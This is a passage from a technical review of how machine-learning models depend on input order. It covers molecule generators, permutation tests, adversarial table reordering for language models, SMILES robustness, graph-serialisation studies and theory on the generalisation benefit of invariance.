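6. Train a small network to predict this order from the attention, gradually replace the random orders with its output, and finally freeze the order.

Yang and colleagues compared the learned order with other orders on text, three-dimensional human poses and a census table. Lower scores are better in every column. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about each token.

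| Order in training | Text, perplexity on WikiText-103 | Poses, average joint error | Census, loss per variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| New random order for each example | 55.6 | 115 mm | 0.3327 |
| One arbitrary order throughout | 56.3 | 99 mm | 0.3260 |
| The dataset's own order | – | 81 mm | 0.3258 |
| Learned order | 39.2 | 79 mm | 0.3255 |

On text, the learned order almost exactly matched normal reading order, although the model had received no information about it. An arbitrary fixed order was no better than random orders on text. When the researchers used OrderGPT's training schedule to switch gradually to an arbitrary order, perplexity was 51.8, so the schedule explains only part of the gain.

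On the census table, by contrast, fixing any order gave 93% of the improvement over random orders, and learning a good order added little. Both results agree with the shuffling experiments on molecules, since random orders were much worse than the learned order on all three datasets.

### How shuffling can fail while these models succeed

KRONOS with random orders had a much harder task than the models that avoid a stored order. Ethanol's nine atoms can form 986,409 partial or complete lists, and a causal Transformer can give a different prediction for each one. NEAT's network depends only on which atoms are present, so the same atoms give just 2⁹ − 1 = 511 possible inputs. A causal model has to learn from examples that many lists require the same prediction, which is built into NEAT's design.

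Growing a molecule along its bonds also rules out most orders. Only 13,464 of ethanol's 362,880 orders, or about 4%, keep the molecule connected at every step, with each new atom bonded to one already placed. This could explain why the Atomic Design Transformer works with random orders and a causal mask. Its orders vary, but they preserve the local pattern that full shuffling destroys. MaskGXT's shuffling within tied orbits is a similar compromise for crystals.

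The reported comparisons don't show how much each difference contributes. PRISMat's ablation does suggest that averaging the labels matters least, because the network with ordinary shuffled labels did nearly as well.

### Permuting the samples after generation

Some graph generators produce all the nodes and edges at once, so they don't need a generation order. They can still depend on the order in which the nodes are stored if their network isn't equivariant. For example, a diffusion model might always generate ethanol with the end carbon as the first node.

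A generator's dependence on order is easy to correct. After drawing a sample x from the trained model, the program draws a uniformly random permutation P and outputs Px. As in Janossy pooling, this averages the model's distribution q over all orders, so every order of a graph becomes equally likely. Reordering a sample doesn't change the graph it describes, so its validity stays the same. Designers can therefore train an unrestricted network on the stored order and avoid the limits of equivariance, such as having to make identical predictions for identical blank atoms. The same step works for an autoregressive model.

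Permuting the samples doesn't make it easier to calculate the probability of a particular graph, which still requires a sum over all n! orders. It also doesn't help a model trained only on the stored order to complete a scaffold, because the user's atoms enter the model before the permutation.

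## Testing whether a trained model still depends on order

Training on random orders encourages a model to ignore order but does not guarantee that it will, and a single misplaced positional encoding can make an invariant design sensitive to order. The dataset checks described earlier show whether there is an order to exploit, but not whether a particular model exploits it. Researchers test for this by reordering the test objects and comparing the model's outputs.

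### The permutation test

1. Freeze the trained model and draw several orders for each test object, using only reorderings that should leave the answer unchanged. Keep the stored order as a reference.
2. Apply each order to everything indexed by element, as when shuffling training data.
3. Run the model on every version. If it gives one output per element, put the outputs back into the stored order.
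4. Compare the outputs for each object with one another, as well as with the correct answer.

Four results are worth reporting. The first is the difference in mean score between the stored order and random orders. The second is how much the predictions for each object vary across its orders, measured for example by the standard deviation of a molecule's predicted energy. The third, for classifiers, is the share of answers that change when the order changes. The fourth is the score when each object is evaluated only in the worst order found for it.

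The spread in predictions across token orders is most informative when compared with the model's typical error. If the typical error is 0.5 and the typical spread is 0.05, order accounts for about 1% of the squared error. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) instead divides the standard deviation by the mean prediction. This makes properties with different units comparable, but the ratio becomes very large when the mean is close to zero.

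Flip rates depend on how researchers define them. Goliakova, Renard and colleagues (2025), in *Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks*, count a question as unstable if even one order changes the answer. Suppose each order has an independent 10% chance of changing the model's usual answer. Under this definition, testing two orders would show a change for 18% of objects, and testing ten would show one for 65%. The share of orders that produce something other than the most common answer would stay near 10%. Reports of a flip rate should therefore state both its definition and the number of orders tested.

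Goliakova and colleagues also tested how many orders are enough. They ran ten language models on multiple-choice questions with every possible order of the answer options, then checked how well smaller samples predicted the full result. One order per option predicted it with a coefficient of determination (R²) above 0.9, while two random orders were much less reliable. But four options have only 24 orders, so this doesn't show how many a molecule needs.

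### Flips that cancel in the average

Reordering tokens can change many of a model's answers without changing its average accuracy. *TIVS* (2026), a study of image tokens, explains that the change in the number of correct answers equals the number of wrong answers that become right minus the number of right answers that become wrong. If reordering corrects 80 of 1,000 predictions and spoils 80 others, accuracy stays the same even though 16% of the predictions have changed.

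With more than two classes, a model can also switch from one wrong answer to another. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) reorders the answer options given to small language models and counts these switches separately, because they don't change accuracy. Their share grows as accuracy falls, since a weaker model gives more wrong answers.

Averaging over many orders doesn't solve the problem. Goliakova and colleagues point out that an average accuracy of 50% can describe two very different models:

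| Measure | Always right on half of the questions | Right on every question in half of the orders |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| Accuracy with the worst order for each question | 50% | 0% |
| Accuracy with the best order for each question | 50% | 100% |
| Questions with a changed answer | 0% | 100% |

Flip rates can also mislead when reported without accuracy. If an object's answer changes between orders, at least one of its answers must be wrong, so with four orders and an average accuracy of 95%, the answer can change for at most 4 × 5% = 20% of objects. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) finds that flip rates fall as accuracy rises even where this limit has no effect (rank correlation −0.88), so a low flip rate may partly reflect an easy test.

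A model that gives every object the same answer is unaffected by order, so *Towards Universal Tabular Embeddings* (2026) also tests for sensitivity to changes in a table's content. Each test has an original table, a copy with reordered rows or columns, and a decoy in which some columns' values have been shuffled separately, so they no longer match their rows. A good model places the original's vector closer to the reordered copy's than to the decoy's. Only two approaches, HyTrel and TARTE, stayed nearly perfect in all nine versions of the test. The others did well after light reordering but fell towards chance or below after strong reordering.

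### The atom index in DiTMC

DiTMC, a model by Frank and colleagues, shows how misleading an ordinary test score can be. It generates conformers, the three-dimensional shapes a molecule can take. In the basic version, a graph network describes each atom's surroundings, and a Transformer moves the atoms from random starting points into place. The Transformer receives neither each atom's position in the input list nor direct information about which pairs of atoms are bonded.

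Frank and colleagues trained a second version of their model that also receives each atom's index in RDKit's list. They tested both versions on small molecules from GEOM-QM9, first with RDKit's indices and then with randomly permuted ones. Precision coverage is the share of generated conformers within 0.5 Å of a reference conformer, and the average error is the mean distance from a generated conformer to its nearest reference.

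| Information added to the basic version | Precision coverage, RDKit order | Precision coverage, permuted | Average error, RDKit order | Average error, permuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.2% | 93.2% | 0.112 Å | 0.112 Å |
| Atom index | 95.5% | 60.0% | 0.093 Å | 0.493 Å |
| Distances in the bond graph | 95.4% | 95.4% | 0.085 Å | 0.085 Å |

With RDKit's order, adding the index appears to improve results modestly. Permuting the indices raises the error more than fivefold, although the molecules are the same. The basic version, which serves as a control, scores the same before and after the permutation, so the permutation itself does not break the evaluation.

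The last version replaces the index with the number of bonds on the shortest path between each pair of atoms, a distance that Graph2SMILES also uses. The model gains as much coverage as it did from the index, has a lower error, and doesn't depend on order.

Another version received information only about the bonded pairs. It reached 95.3% coverage and an error of 0.092 Å, almost the same as the version with the index. This suggests that the model had used the index as a proxy for the bonds, since adjacent atoms in RDKit's list are often bonded. When an index improves a model's score, it is worth identifying the structural information it replaces and supplying that directly.

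The choice of summary statistic also affects whether a test reveals dependence on order. Recall coverage is the share of reference conformers that at least one generated conformer matches. Its mean fell from 96.6% to 82.3% after the permutation, but its median over molecules stayed at 100%. High recall is also easier to achieve than high precision, because the model generates two conformers for every reference and each reference needs only one close match.

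### Searching for the worst order of a table

Testing a model on random orders shows how it typically behaves, but a few rare orders may do much more harm. In *The Power of Order*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026) search for these rare orders in table question answering, where a language model answers a question about a table given as text. They keep the header on top but allow the other rows and all the columns to move, so a table with ten data rows and five columns has 10! × 5!, or about 435 million, possible layouts.

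Their method, Adversarial Table Permutation (ATP), avoids trying them one by one:

1. Replace the permutation with adjustable weights, as in soft matching with Sinkhorn's algorithm.
2. Mix the vectors of the table's tokens according to these weights. Position numbers can't be mixed, so give them the nearest real permutation, which the Hungarian algorithm finds.
3. Adjust the weights to make the correct answer less likely. An entropy penalty pushes them towards 0 or 1, so that they come to resemble a real permutation.
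4. Convert the final weights into a real permutation and test the model on that table.

The second step is needed only during the search, and the final attack is an ordinary table in a different order. Another language model, Gemini 2.5, scores how well each answer agrees with the reference, from 0 to 1, without being given the table. The scores below come from two question sets, WTQ and TATQA.

| Model and question set | Original order | One random order | Worst of 20 random orders | ATP |
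|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, WTQ | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, WTQ | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| TableLLM-8B, WTQ | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, TATQA | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, TATQA | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

ATP always reduced performance the most, even for TableLLM, a model trained specifically for tables. But a single random order caused most of the loss. For Qwen on WTQ, it accounted for 0.14 of the 0.21 drop.

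Taking the worst of 20 random orders lowered Qwen's score by only another 0.03. If the researchers picked the order with the lowest score, this drop is surprisingly small, because a model whose answers varied freely between random orders would have scored much lower. The original order therefore seems to be special, and almost any shuffle seems to lose most of the answers that reordering can lose. Perhaps many tables follow a helpful order, such as by date, or the original tables were in the models' training data.

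Some questions may also have depended on the order. Dong and colleagues removed 3% of the WTQ questions after searching for words such as "first", "last" and "top" and checking the results by hand. This search could have missed a question about the "next" entry in a list, and a changed answer to that question would not be a mistake.

Moving columns generally lowered scores more than moving rows. With ATP, Llama's score on WTQ fell to 0.35 when only rows moved and to 0.31 when only columns moved. Dong and colleagues suggest that this is because the text lists the table row by row. Moving a row leaves the text within it intact, while moving a column changes the text of every row.

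ATP needs access to a model's internal gradients, so it works directly only on open models. An evolutionary search, which keeps the most harmful orders and recombines them, needs only the model's answers. With 30 queries per question, it lowered Qwen's WTQ score to 0.29, slightly below its score on the worst of 20 random orders. Neither search guarantees that the order it finds is the worst, so any report of a worst-case score should state the search method and number of tries. Dong and colleagues also found order dependence in GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 with simpler attacks, but all the models they tested date from 2025 or earlier.

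### Chemical language models and equivalent SMILES strings

Tests on SMILES strings check whether a model treats different spellings of the same molecule alike. In *Measuring Chemical LLM robustness to molecular representations*, Ganeeva, Khrabrov and colleagues (2025) test this without training a model on any new task. They rewrite the string for every molecule in a collection and check whether the model's vector for each original string is closest to the vector for its own rewritten version. One collection contains 918 molecules with the same formula, C9H12N2O, so counting atoms can't reveal the right match. They conclude that chemical language models of several designs are not robust to rewriting.

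A model can make the same prediction from different vectors, so other studies compare its answers. *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2025) asked reasoning models to match the atoms in two strings for the same molecule. OpenAI's o3-mini-high succeeded 52% of the time with fully random strings and 69% of the time with strings that started at random atoms but otherwise followed canonical rules. These latter strings share long runs of identical characters, which a model can match without working out the molecule. *MolecularIQ* (2026) also found that accuracy fell consistently on random strings, and that it fell when only the numbers that mark ring closures changed.

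A rewritten string can differ in more than atom order, and the other differences can also affect a model's predictions. SMILES can write an aromatic ring such as benzene in lowercase, as c1ccccc1, or in Kekulé form with alternating single and double bonds, as C1=CC=CC=C1. In *Molecular notation can act as a shortcut in AI benchmark evaluation*, Kikuchi, Yoshikai and colleagues (2025) report that in ClinTox, a dataset on the clinical toxicity of drugs, all 96 molecules written entirely in Kekulé form belonged to the positive class. When they rewrote only the 17 such strings among the 294 test molecules, a trained classifier's area under the ROC curve, the chance that it ranks a random positive above a random negative, fell from 0.967 to 0.663.

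Across ClinTox and a second dataset, rewriting the strings had also changed the atom order in 32 of 195 test pairs. Kikuchi and colleagues therefore ran another experiment in which both strings listed the atoms and bonds in the same order. The classifier still gave the Kekulé form a higher probability for 204 of 205 ClinTox molecules, so order can't explain the effect. A test for order dependence needs to do the opposite, keeping the notation fixed and changing the atom order.

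Their work also shows why the model has to stay frozen. On four other benchmarks, they trained a separate classifier for each notation, and the scores differed by at most 0.014. Each classifier had adapted to its notation, which hid how sensitive the encoder was. On SIDER, one of these benchmarks, the full model rebuilt 19% of the molecules from the dataset's own strings and 95% from RDKit's.

Converting every input to a canonical string can remove a model's dependence on order. In *SAT*, Kang, Pyeon and Jung (2026) gave trained models ten notations for each of 100 molecules, on 13 prediction tasks. All the models that canonicalised their inputs made identical predictions across a molecule's notations, but a model using Smirk, a way of splitting strings into tokens without canonicalising them, did not. It is best to test both the complete program as users will run it and the model without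 the canonicalising step. The first test shows whether order affects the predictions users get, and the second shows what happens if someone skips the step or changes the software. Many readers could not repeat such a test from a published article, since Kikuchi and colleagues found no description of how the strings were prepared in 71 of 174 articles and their supplements.

The canonicalising step needs its own test. *Weisfeiler-Leman Is Incomplete on Simple Spectrum Graphs, so Canonicalize Them* (2026) takes 200 graphs from each dataset, shuffles each one five times, and counts how often the canonical encodings differ by more than 10⁻⁶. *Where to cut, how deep* (2026) simulates a change of software by rewriting molecule strings with the chemistry toolkit Open Babel, and uses another toolkit, RDKit, to confirm that each string still describes the same molecule.

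### The OpenKIM check

Physicists and materials scientists routinely test the permutation symmetry of interatomic potentials, models that compute energies and forces from atomic positions. OpenKIM, a public repository of these models, runs Tadmor's *vc-permutation-symmetry* check, which requires that swapping atoms of the same element leave the energy and forces unchanged.

The check for a magnesium–tin potential uses three randomly distorted crystals of 64 atoms: one of magnesium, one of tin, and one a random mixture of the two. It randomly swaps atoms of the same element, runs the potential again, and compares the total energy and the force on every atom. The potential passes if the results agree to within a relative error of 10⁻⁸.

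Swapping a magnesium atom with a tin atom would create a different crystal unless their element labels moved too. The check avoids this by swapping only atoms of the same element, which leaves the order of the labels unchanged. It therefore can't detect whether a model depends on where each element appears in the list. A stricter version would also swap atoms of different elements and move their labels with them.

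### False alarms

Because of rounding, even an exactly invariant model rarely gives identical numbers for every order. The magnesium crystal's two energies in the OpenKIM check were 132.35041509630352 and 132.3504150963034, a relative difference of about 10⁻¹⁵. A test therefore needs a tolerance, and a larger one for the many neural networks that use less precise arithmetic. Rounding may even change the predicted class when two classes are almost tied.

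Randomness in the model can look like order dependence too. If a language model samples its answers, some will change even when the table stays the same, and the worst of 20 answers will partly reflect this random variation. Running the same order 20 times gives a baseline.

For generators that start from random noise, the noise has to be reordered along with the atoms. Fixing the random seed alone would still give the first random position to the first atom in the list, which may now be a different atom. Comparing single predictions instead of finished samples also helps, because small differences can build up over the many steps needed to finish a sample. To test how its generator responds to rotations, *TABASCO* adds noise to a known molecule, runs the model once to predict the finished structure, and compares the predictions for rotated copies. The same procedure works with reordered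 copies.

The score itself may depend on order, as the packing scores for identical molecules did. Frank and colleagues warn of a related problem with their distance measure for conformers. If DiTMC swaps ethanol's two carbons, the result may still be a good ethanol molecule, but the measure counts both carbons as misplaced. Part of the error after permuting the indices may come from such swaps, which are still mistakes if the user needs to know which atom is which.

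Shuffling the inputs but leaving their labels in the old order causes the largest false alarms, because even a perfect model will seem to make large errors. The same mistake also spoils training. Running the test on a model known to be equivariant exposes the mistake, because that model's score should not change when the labels are reordered correctly.

A model can also pass the test only because the shuffled order never reached it. For instance, a data loader that canonicalises every molecule will undo the reordering. Comparing the original and shuffled tokens or atom lists just before they enter the model shows whether this has happened.

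## What enforcing invariance does to generalisation

A model that passes the permutation test may be more or less accurate than one that fails it, depending largely on the orders in which new data arrive. Ignoring order helps when all orders are equally likely, but it can reduce accuracy when new data follow the same ordering convention as the training data.

### When every order is equally likely

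Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, proved the basic result. Suppose that the right answer doesn't depend on order and that each object appears in all its orders equally often. Let f be any predictor and f̄ its average over all orders. Then

E[(y − f)²] − E[(y − f̄)²] = E[(f − f̄)²].

The right-hand side can't be negative, so averaging over orders never raises the expected squared error, and it lowers the error whenever f depends on order. This is the variance identity from the section on random reordering, extended to all objects and to noisy labels, and it holds however f was trained.

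Averaging a model's outputs over all orders can increase its error if some orders are more likely than others. When the label is 1, the earlier model outputs 0.9 for half of the orders and 0.5 for the other half, so the averaged output is 0.7. If all orders are equally likely, averaging reduces the expected squared error from 0.13 to 0.09. If new objects always come in an order that gives 0.9, averaging raises the squared error from 0.01 to 0.09.

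For linear regression, the size of the benefit can be calculated exactly. Suppose that each object is a list of ten numbers and the model predicts a weighted sum of them. If order never matters, the ten true weights must be equal, so there is only one value to learn. Let the numbers be independent Gaussians with equal variance, and let the model learn from 50 examples by least squares. The excess error, meaning the squared error beyond the unavoidable noise in the labels, is then the following fraction of the noise variance:

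- Fitting ten separate weights gives 10/(50 − 10 − 1) = 10/39, or about 0.26.
- Fitting ten weights and then replacing each with their average gives 1/39, or about 0.026.
- Fitting one shared weight from the start gives 1/(50 − 1 − 1) = 1/48, or about 0.021.

Elesedy and Zaidi's theorem gives the difference of 9/39 between the first two results, and Lawrence and colleagues give the formula for the third. They also show that, in a linear model, training on every order of every example is equivalent to using a shared weight.

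The benefit of sharing a weight shrinks as data accumulate. With 12 examples, the excess error is 10 times the noise variance for separate weights and 0.1 times for a shared one. With 1,000 examples, the figures are 0.010 and 0.001. The shared weight's error is still ten times smaller, but both errors are negligible.

Invariance helps even with noise-free labels when there are fewer examples than weights. Many sets of weights then fit the data perfectly, and least squares usually picks the smallest. With five examples, that choice leaves an average of 50% of the variance in the answers unexplained. Averaging the weights after fitting reduces this to 29%. A model with one shared weight finds the exact answer from a single example.

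### How many examples invariance saves

Other theorems describe the benefit as a reduction in the training data needed. Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, study kernel ridge regression, which predicts from a new object's similarity to the training examples and penalises complicated functions. They prove that invariance to a finite group multiplies the effective number of examples by the size of the group. A set or graph with m elements has m! permutations, so n examples are as effective as n × m! would be without the invariance.

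Their bound on the excess error is proportional to

(σ²V / (n|G|))^(s/(s + d/2)),

where σ² is the noise variance, V the volume of the input space, d its dimension, |G| the size of the group and s the smoothness of the true function. For sets of five angles, d is 5 and |G| is 5! = 120. If s is also 5, the exponent is 2/3, and invariance lowers the bound by a factor of 120^(2/3), or about 24. The exponent itself doesn't change, so permutation invariance gives the model a head start but doesn't make its error fall faster as data accumulate. Invariance to rotations can do both, because a continuous group also reduces the dimension d.

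These results assume a smooth invariant function and sets of a fixed size. Saving a factor of m! is also unrealistic for large objects, since for a molecule with 20 atoms it would be 2.4 × 10^18. *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (2021) shows that the saving depends on the number of examples and reaches the size of the group only in the limit of very large datasets.

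With few examples, a model can learn only simple functions, and invariance rules out a smaller share of those than of complex ones. For example, a linear function of ten variables has 10 coefficients, and invariance leaves 1 free, a tenfold reduction. The degree-2 terms of a polynomial in ten variables have 55 coefficients, and invariance leaves 2, a reduction of about 28-fold. At degree 10, it leaves 42 out of 92,378, a reduction of about 2,200-fold. The ratio approaches 10!, or about 3.6 million, only at much higher degrees.

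For deep networks, *Improved Generalization Bounds of Group Invariant / Equivariant Deep Networks* (2019) proves that a larger symmetry group gives a better bound on the error, and that permutation-invariant networks can still represent a wide range of functions. But a better bound doesn't guarantee a lower error. Elesedy and Zaidi point out that such bounds describe the worst case. On many common datasets, ordinary training might find a nearly invariant solution even when invariance isn't enforced.

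### When the stored order is informative

Lawrence and colleagues note that theoretical results on the benefits of symmetry almost always assume that every order is equally likely. They drop this assumption for ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large weights) but still assume that the true function is invariant. With more examples than weights and a vanishingly small penalty, building in invariance still always helps, even on data stored in a single order, but averaging a trained model's outputs over reorderings of the input can make its predictions much worse.

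For example, suppose that each object is a pair of numbers and the label is their sum plus noise. The dataset always lists the more variable number first. The first number has a standard deviation of 1 and the second 0.1. From 50 examples, ordinary regression learns the first weight well and the second badly, because the second number hardly varies. On data stored the same way, the error in the second weight has little effect on predictions, because that weight multiplies only small numbers. Averaging the two weights to make the model invariant applies half of that error to the large numbers too.

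The formulas of Lawrence and colleagues give the excess errors for the stored order, and the same calculation extends to random orders. The table shows these errors as multiples of the noise variance.

| Model | Tested in the stored order | Tested in random orders |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate weights | 0.043 | 1.09 |
| Two separate weights, averaged after training | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| One shared weight | 0.021 | 0.021 |

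Averaging halves the error on random orders but makes it about 13 times larger on the stored order. Sharing the weight from the start gives the lowest error on both.

The result can differ when a model has more weights than examples, as many neural networks do. Lawrence and colleagues divide the inputs into invariant features, such as the sum of a list, and order-dependent ones, such as the first number minus the last. In their model, the storage convention makes some invariant features each vary almost in step with an order-dependent partner, while all other features vary little. They prove that if there are fewer such pairs than examples, enforcing invariance raises the error on data stored the same way, even though the true answer depends only on the invariant features.

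A model with this many weights fits both the signal and the noise in its training labels. The fitted noise does less harm when spread over many weak features, and enforcing invariance removes some of those features. Extra features usually make the signal harder to find, but here the order-dependent features carry the same signal as their invariant partners, so a model without enforced invariance avoids that drawback.

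Suppose there are 100 examples and 1,000 features. Of the features, 200 are invariant, and 20 of those have order-dependent partners. The standard formula for large datasets then gives an excess error of about 0.36 times the noise variance for ordinary regression and 1.25 times with invariance enforced. But the ordinary model splits its weight equally between each of the 20 features and its partner, so when the data arrive in other orders, the order-dependent half of its prediction no longer follows the signal.

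Enforcing invariance can also worsen generalisation, even on perfectly symmetric data. Regression without a penalty on large weights is least stable when the number of features is close to the number of examples. With exactly 100 examples, reducing 1,000 features to 100 invariant ones would therefore make generalisation worse.

### Experiments with rotated molecules and shapes

Lawrence and colleagues also compared invariant and ordinary models on real datasets, though for rotations rather than permutations. Their two-sample test had shown that the molecules in QM9 and the shapes in ModelNet40 have preferred orientations. They trained one ordinary network on the stored orientations and another on randomly rotated copies, then compared both with a rotation-equivariant network. The table shows the average error in predicting the dipole moments of QM9 molecules, in debye (D), and the accuracy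 in classifying ModelNet40 shapes.

| Model | QM9 error, stored | QM9 error, rotated | ModelNet40 accuracy, stored | ModelNet40 accuracy, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on stored orientations | 0.275 D | 0.471 D | 78.1% | 16.9% |
| Trained on random rotations | 0.245 D | 0.243 D | 62.0% | 62.4% |
| Equivariant network | 0.131 D | Same by design | 60.1% | Same by design |

On ModelNet40, training on random rotations lowered accuracy by 16 points on shapes in their usual orientation and raised it by 45 points on rotated ones, so the better model depends on how new shapes will be oriented. On QM9, random rotations reduced the error in both tests, and the equivariant network roughly halved it. That network also has a different design, so symmetry may not explain the whole improvement.

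These results fit those from the task-dependent metric described earlier, which showed that orientation helps to predict the category of a ModelNet40 shape but helps little in predicting the properties of a QM9 molecule. An ordinary network trained without rotations beat the equivariant one on the version of QM7b with aligned dipole moments, where orientation reveals the answer.

Rotation symmetry helps on QM9 even though the dataset's molecules are almost perfectly aligned. Lawrence and colleagues suggest that this is because smaller parts of the molecules are much less aligned. Their classifier told stored examples from rotated ones with 98.3% accuracy when given whole molecules, but with 65.9% accuracy when given only an atom's local surroundings. The same chemical group appears in many orientations, and an equivariant network can apply what it learns from one to all the others. The researchers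 have not shown that this causes the improvement. A similar effect is possible for atom order, since the same group can appear early in one molecule's list and late in another's.

Experiments with atom order also gave different results on familiar and unfamiliar orders. DiTMC's atom index improved its conformers when the atoms were in RDKit's order but ruined many of them in other orders. Generators can always use their own order, so discarding the convention can make their results worse with no benefit in return, as it did for KRONOS.

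### Fine-tuning on one way of writing graphs

Language models have no built-in graph symmetry, so they have to learn it. In *Lost in Serialization*, Herbst and colleagues tested how fine-tuning and model size affect this, using 49 Erdős tasks with 100 graphs each. They compared three pairs of models:

- Qwen2.5, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, had no special training on graph problems.
- G1, in the same two sizes, is Qwen2.5 after fine-tuning on Erdős, first on worked examples and then by reinforcement learning.
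- OpenAI's gpt-oss, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, had no special training on graph problems either.

The researchers randomly renumbered each graph's nodes ten times, and also changed the edge order and the text format. They collected more than 1.5 million answers, all with random sampling switched off so that identical inputs gave identical outputs.

In the familiar format, fine-tuning raised average accuracy on 47 of the tasks from 24% to 63% for the smaller model and from 34% to 69% for the larger one. Its effect on order dependence was mixed. Renumbering the nodes lowered G1's accuracy more than Qwen's, but G1's numerical answers varied less, mainly because it reasoned better. On some of the hardest tasks, however, fine-tuning made the answers steadier without making them much more accurate.

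Changes to the edges reduced accuracy more. Erdős gives each graph as a list of edges, and G1 came to depend heavily on this format. The larger G1 model counted edges correctly in 97% of graphs in the original format, but in only 25% when the text listed each node's neighbours instead. The larger gpt-oss model scored about 90% in both formats.

Shuffling a sorted edge list also hurt G1 the most on average. On the task of pairing nodes from two groups, the larger G1 model's accuracy fell from 85% to 8%, while the larger gpt-oss model's fell from 94% to 70%. Some of this loss may come from extra searching rather than a shortcut, because a sorted list keeps many of a node's edges together and a shuffled one forces the model to search the whole list. Renumbering the nodes doesn't add this work.

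The format of the text had a similar effect. Herbst and colleagues wrote the same edges in the Erdős format, in JSON and as code for two graph libraries. The standard deviation of accuracy across these formats, averaged over tasks, was about 10 points for both G1 models, 6 for both Qwen models, 5 for the smaller gpt-oss model and 3 for the larger. Most of G1's variation came from one of the code formats, which lists the starting nodes of all the edges and then all their end nodes.

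To find out whether fine-tuning had taught G1 something general about graphs, the researchers created 12 new tasks based on the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of graph matrices, and tested only Qwen and G1 on them. The table shows the average percentage error on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Easy tasks | Medium tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 35.0 | 53.9 | 56.6 |
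| G1, 3 billion parameters | 30.3 | 55.7 | 59.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 19.7 | 50.1 | 51.3 |
| G1, 7 billion parameters | 20.8 | 49.6 | 40.0 |

The larger G1 model beat its Qwen counterpart on only 7 of the 12 tasks. On half the tasks, it did no better than always guessing the average answer. Fine-tuning had doubled accuracy on familiar problems but did not reliably help with new ones.

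Herbst and colleagues conclude that larger models without fine-tuning are more robust, but their comparison doesn't isolate size, because gpt-oss also comes from a different developer and reasons at length before answering. The larger gpt-oss model was also much slower, taking 32 seconds per question on one graphics processor, compared with 1.2 seconds for the larger G1 model.

### Recognising a renumbered graph

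Two graphs are isomorphic if renumbering the nodes of one can turn it into the other. Asking a model whether two graphs are isomorphic therefore directly tests whether it can ignore the numbering. *Detecting Differences Is Not Understanding Structure* (Thushalika, Kishanthan and Hevapathige, 2026) ran this test on GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, using 400 pairs of non-isomorphic graphs and 400 pairs in which the second graph was a renumbered copy of the first.

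The models correctly rejected 91.5 to 100% of the different pairs, depending on the prompt and format, but recognised at most 39.2% of the renumbered copies. Gemini recognised almost none, even when the prompt explained that node numbers are arbitrary. The same explanation raised Llama's score from 6.0% to 39.2% in its best format, but only from 2.0% to 4.5% when the graphs were written as adjacency matrices. With both kinds of pair weighted equally, accuracy ranged from 49.8% to 68.7%, compared with 50% for guessing.

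The result doesn't prove that renumbering confused the models. A model that answers "not isomorphic" to everything would also reject every renumbered copy, and Thushalika and colleagues did not check whether the models could recognise two identical texts as the same graph. They also tested older models and asked for an answer without any reasoning, so the scores may be a poor guide to current models that work through a problem first. The study does show that testing only one kind of pair can be misleading. On pairs of different graphs, the models scored at least 88% even in the hardest category, where both graphs had the same number of nodes and edges and the same number of neighbours per node.

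### Whether built-in symmetry still pays at scale

The linear example suggests that invariance matters less with more data, because an unconstrained model can learn the symmetry. *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (Elhag, Morehead and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence from molecules, but again for rotations. The researchers trained a Transformer with 14 million parameters to predict energies and forces on 1, 2 and 4 million structures from OMol25.

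One version, TransAug, learned from randomly rotated molecules. The other, TransIP, added a loss that works like a consistency penalty. A small network receives a rotation and the model's internal description of a molecule, and predicts what the description should be for the rotated molecule. The loss penalises the difference between the predicted and actual descriptions.

| Training structures | Energy error, TransAug | Energy error, TransIP | Force error, TransAug | Force error, TransIP |
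|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.120 eV per atom | 0.058 eV per atom | 0.60 eV/Å | 0.26 eV/Å |
| 4 million | 0.024 eV per atom | 0.022 eV per atom | 0.18 eV/Å | 0.15 eV/Å |

The extra loss halved the energy error with 1 million structures but made little difference with 4 million. Its advantage on forces shrank from 58% to 19%. Each model trained for five epochs, so larger datasets also meant more training, and the comparison can't separate the effects of data and compute.

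Larger models didn't make the penalty unnecessary either. Elhag and colleagues also trained TransIP and TransAug with 85 and 302 million parameters for a limited number of steps. TransIP improved with size, while TransAug got worse, though longer training might have changed this result.

Networks with built-in rotation symmetry still had much lower errors. After 40 passes through the 4 million structures, TransIP had an energy error of 0.018 eV per atom and a force error of 0.104 eV/Å. A small equivariant network, eSEN, reached 0.0019 and 0.011 after 80 passes, both about nine times lower. The difference in training time makes the comparison unfair, but it probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because going from 5 to 40 passes reduced TransIP's force error by only 29%. The networks also differ in ways other than symmetry.

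The evidence on scale is less direct for permutations. The billion-parameter Transformer trained on OMol25 was nearly invariant to atom order even with positional encodings, and the larger gpt-oss model was the most stable in the tests by Herbst and colleagues. Large models can therefore learn to ignore much of the order, but neither result shows whether building in invariance would still improve accuracy.

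The two symmetries also differ in how much computation they require. Rotation-equivariant networks often need computationally intensive operations, so giving up the symmetry can free resources for a larger model or more data. A Transformer needs no extra operations to be permutation-equivariant, so giving up this symmetry saves no computation. The case for learning permutation symmetry from data is therefore strongest where equivariance limits what a model can do, such as when a denoiser has to distinguish identical blank atoms.
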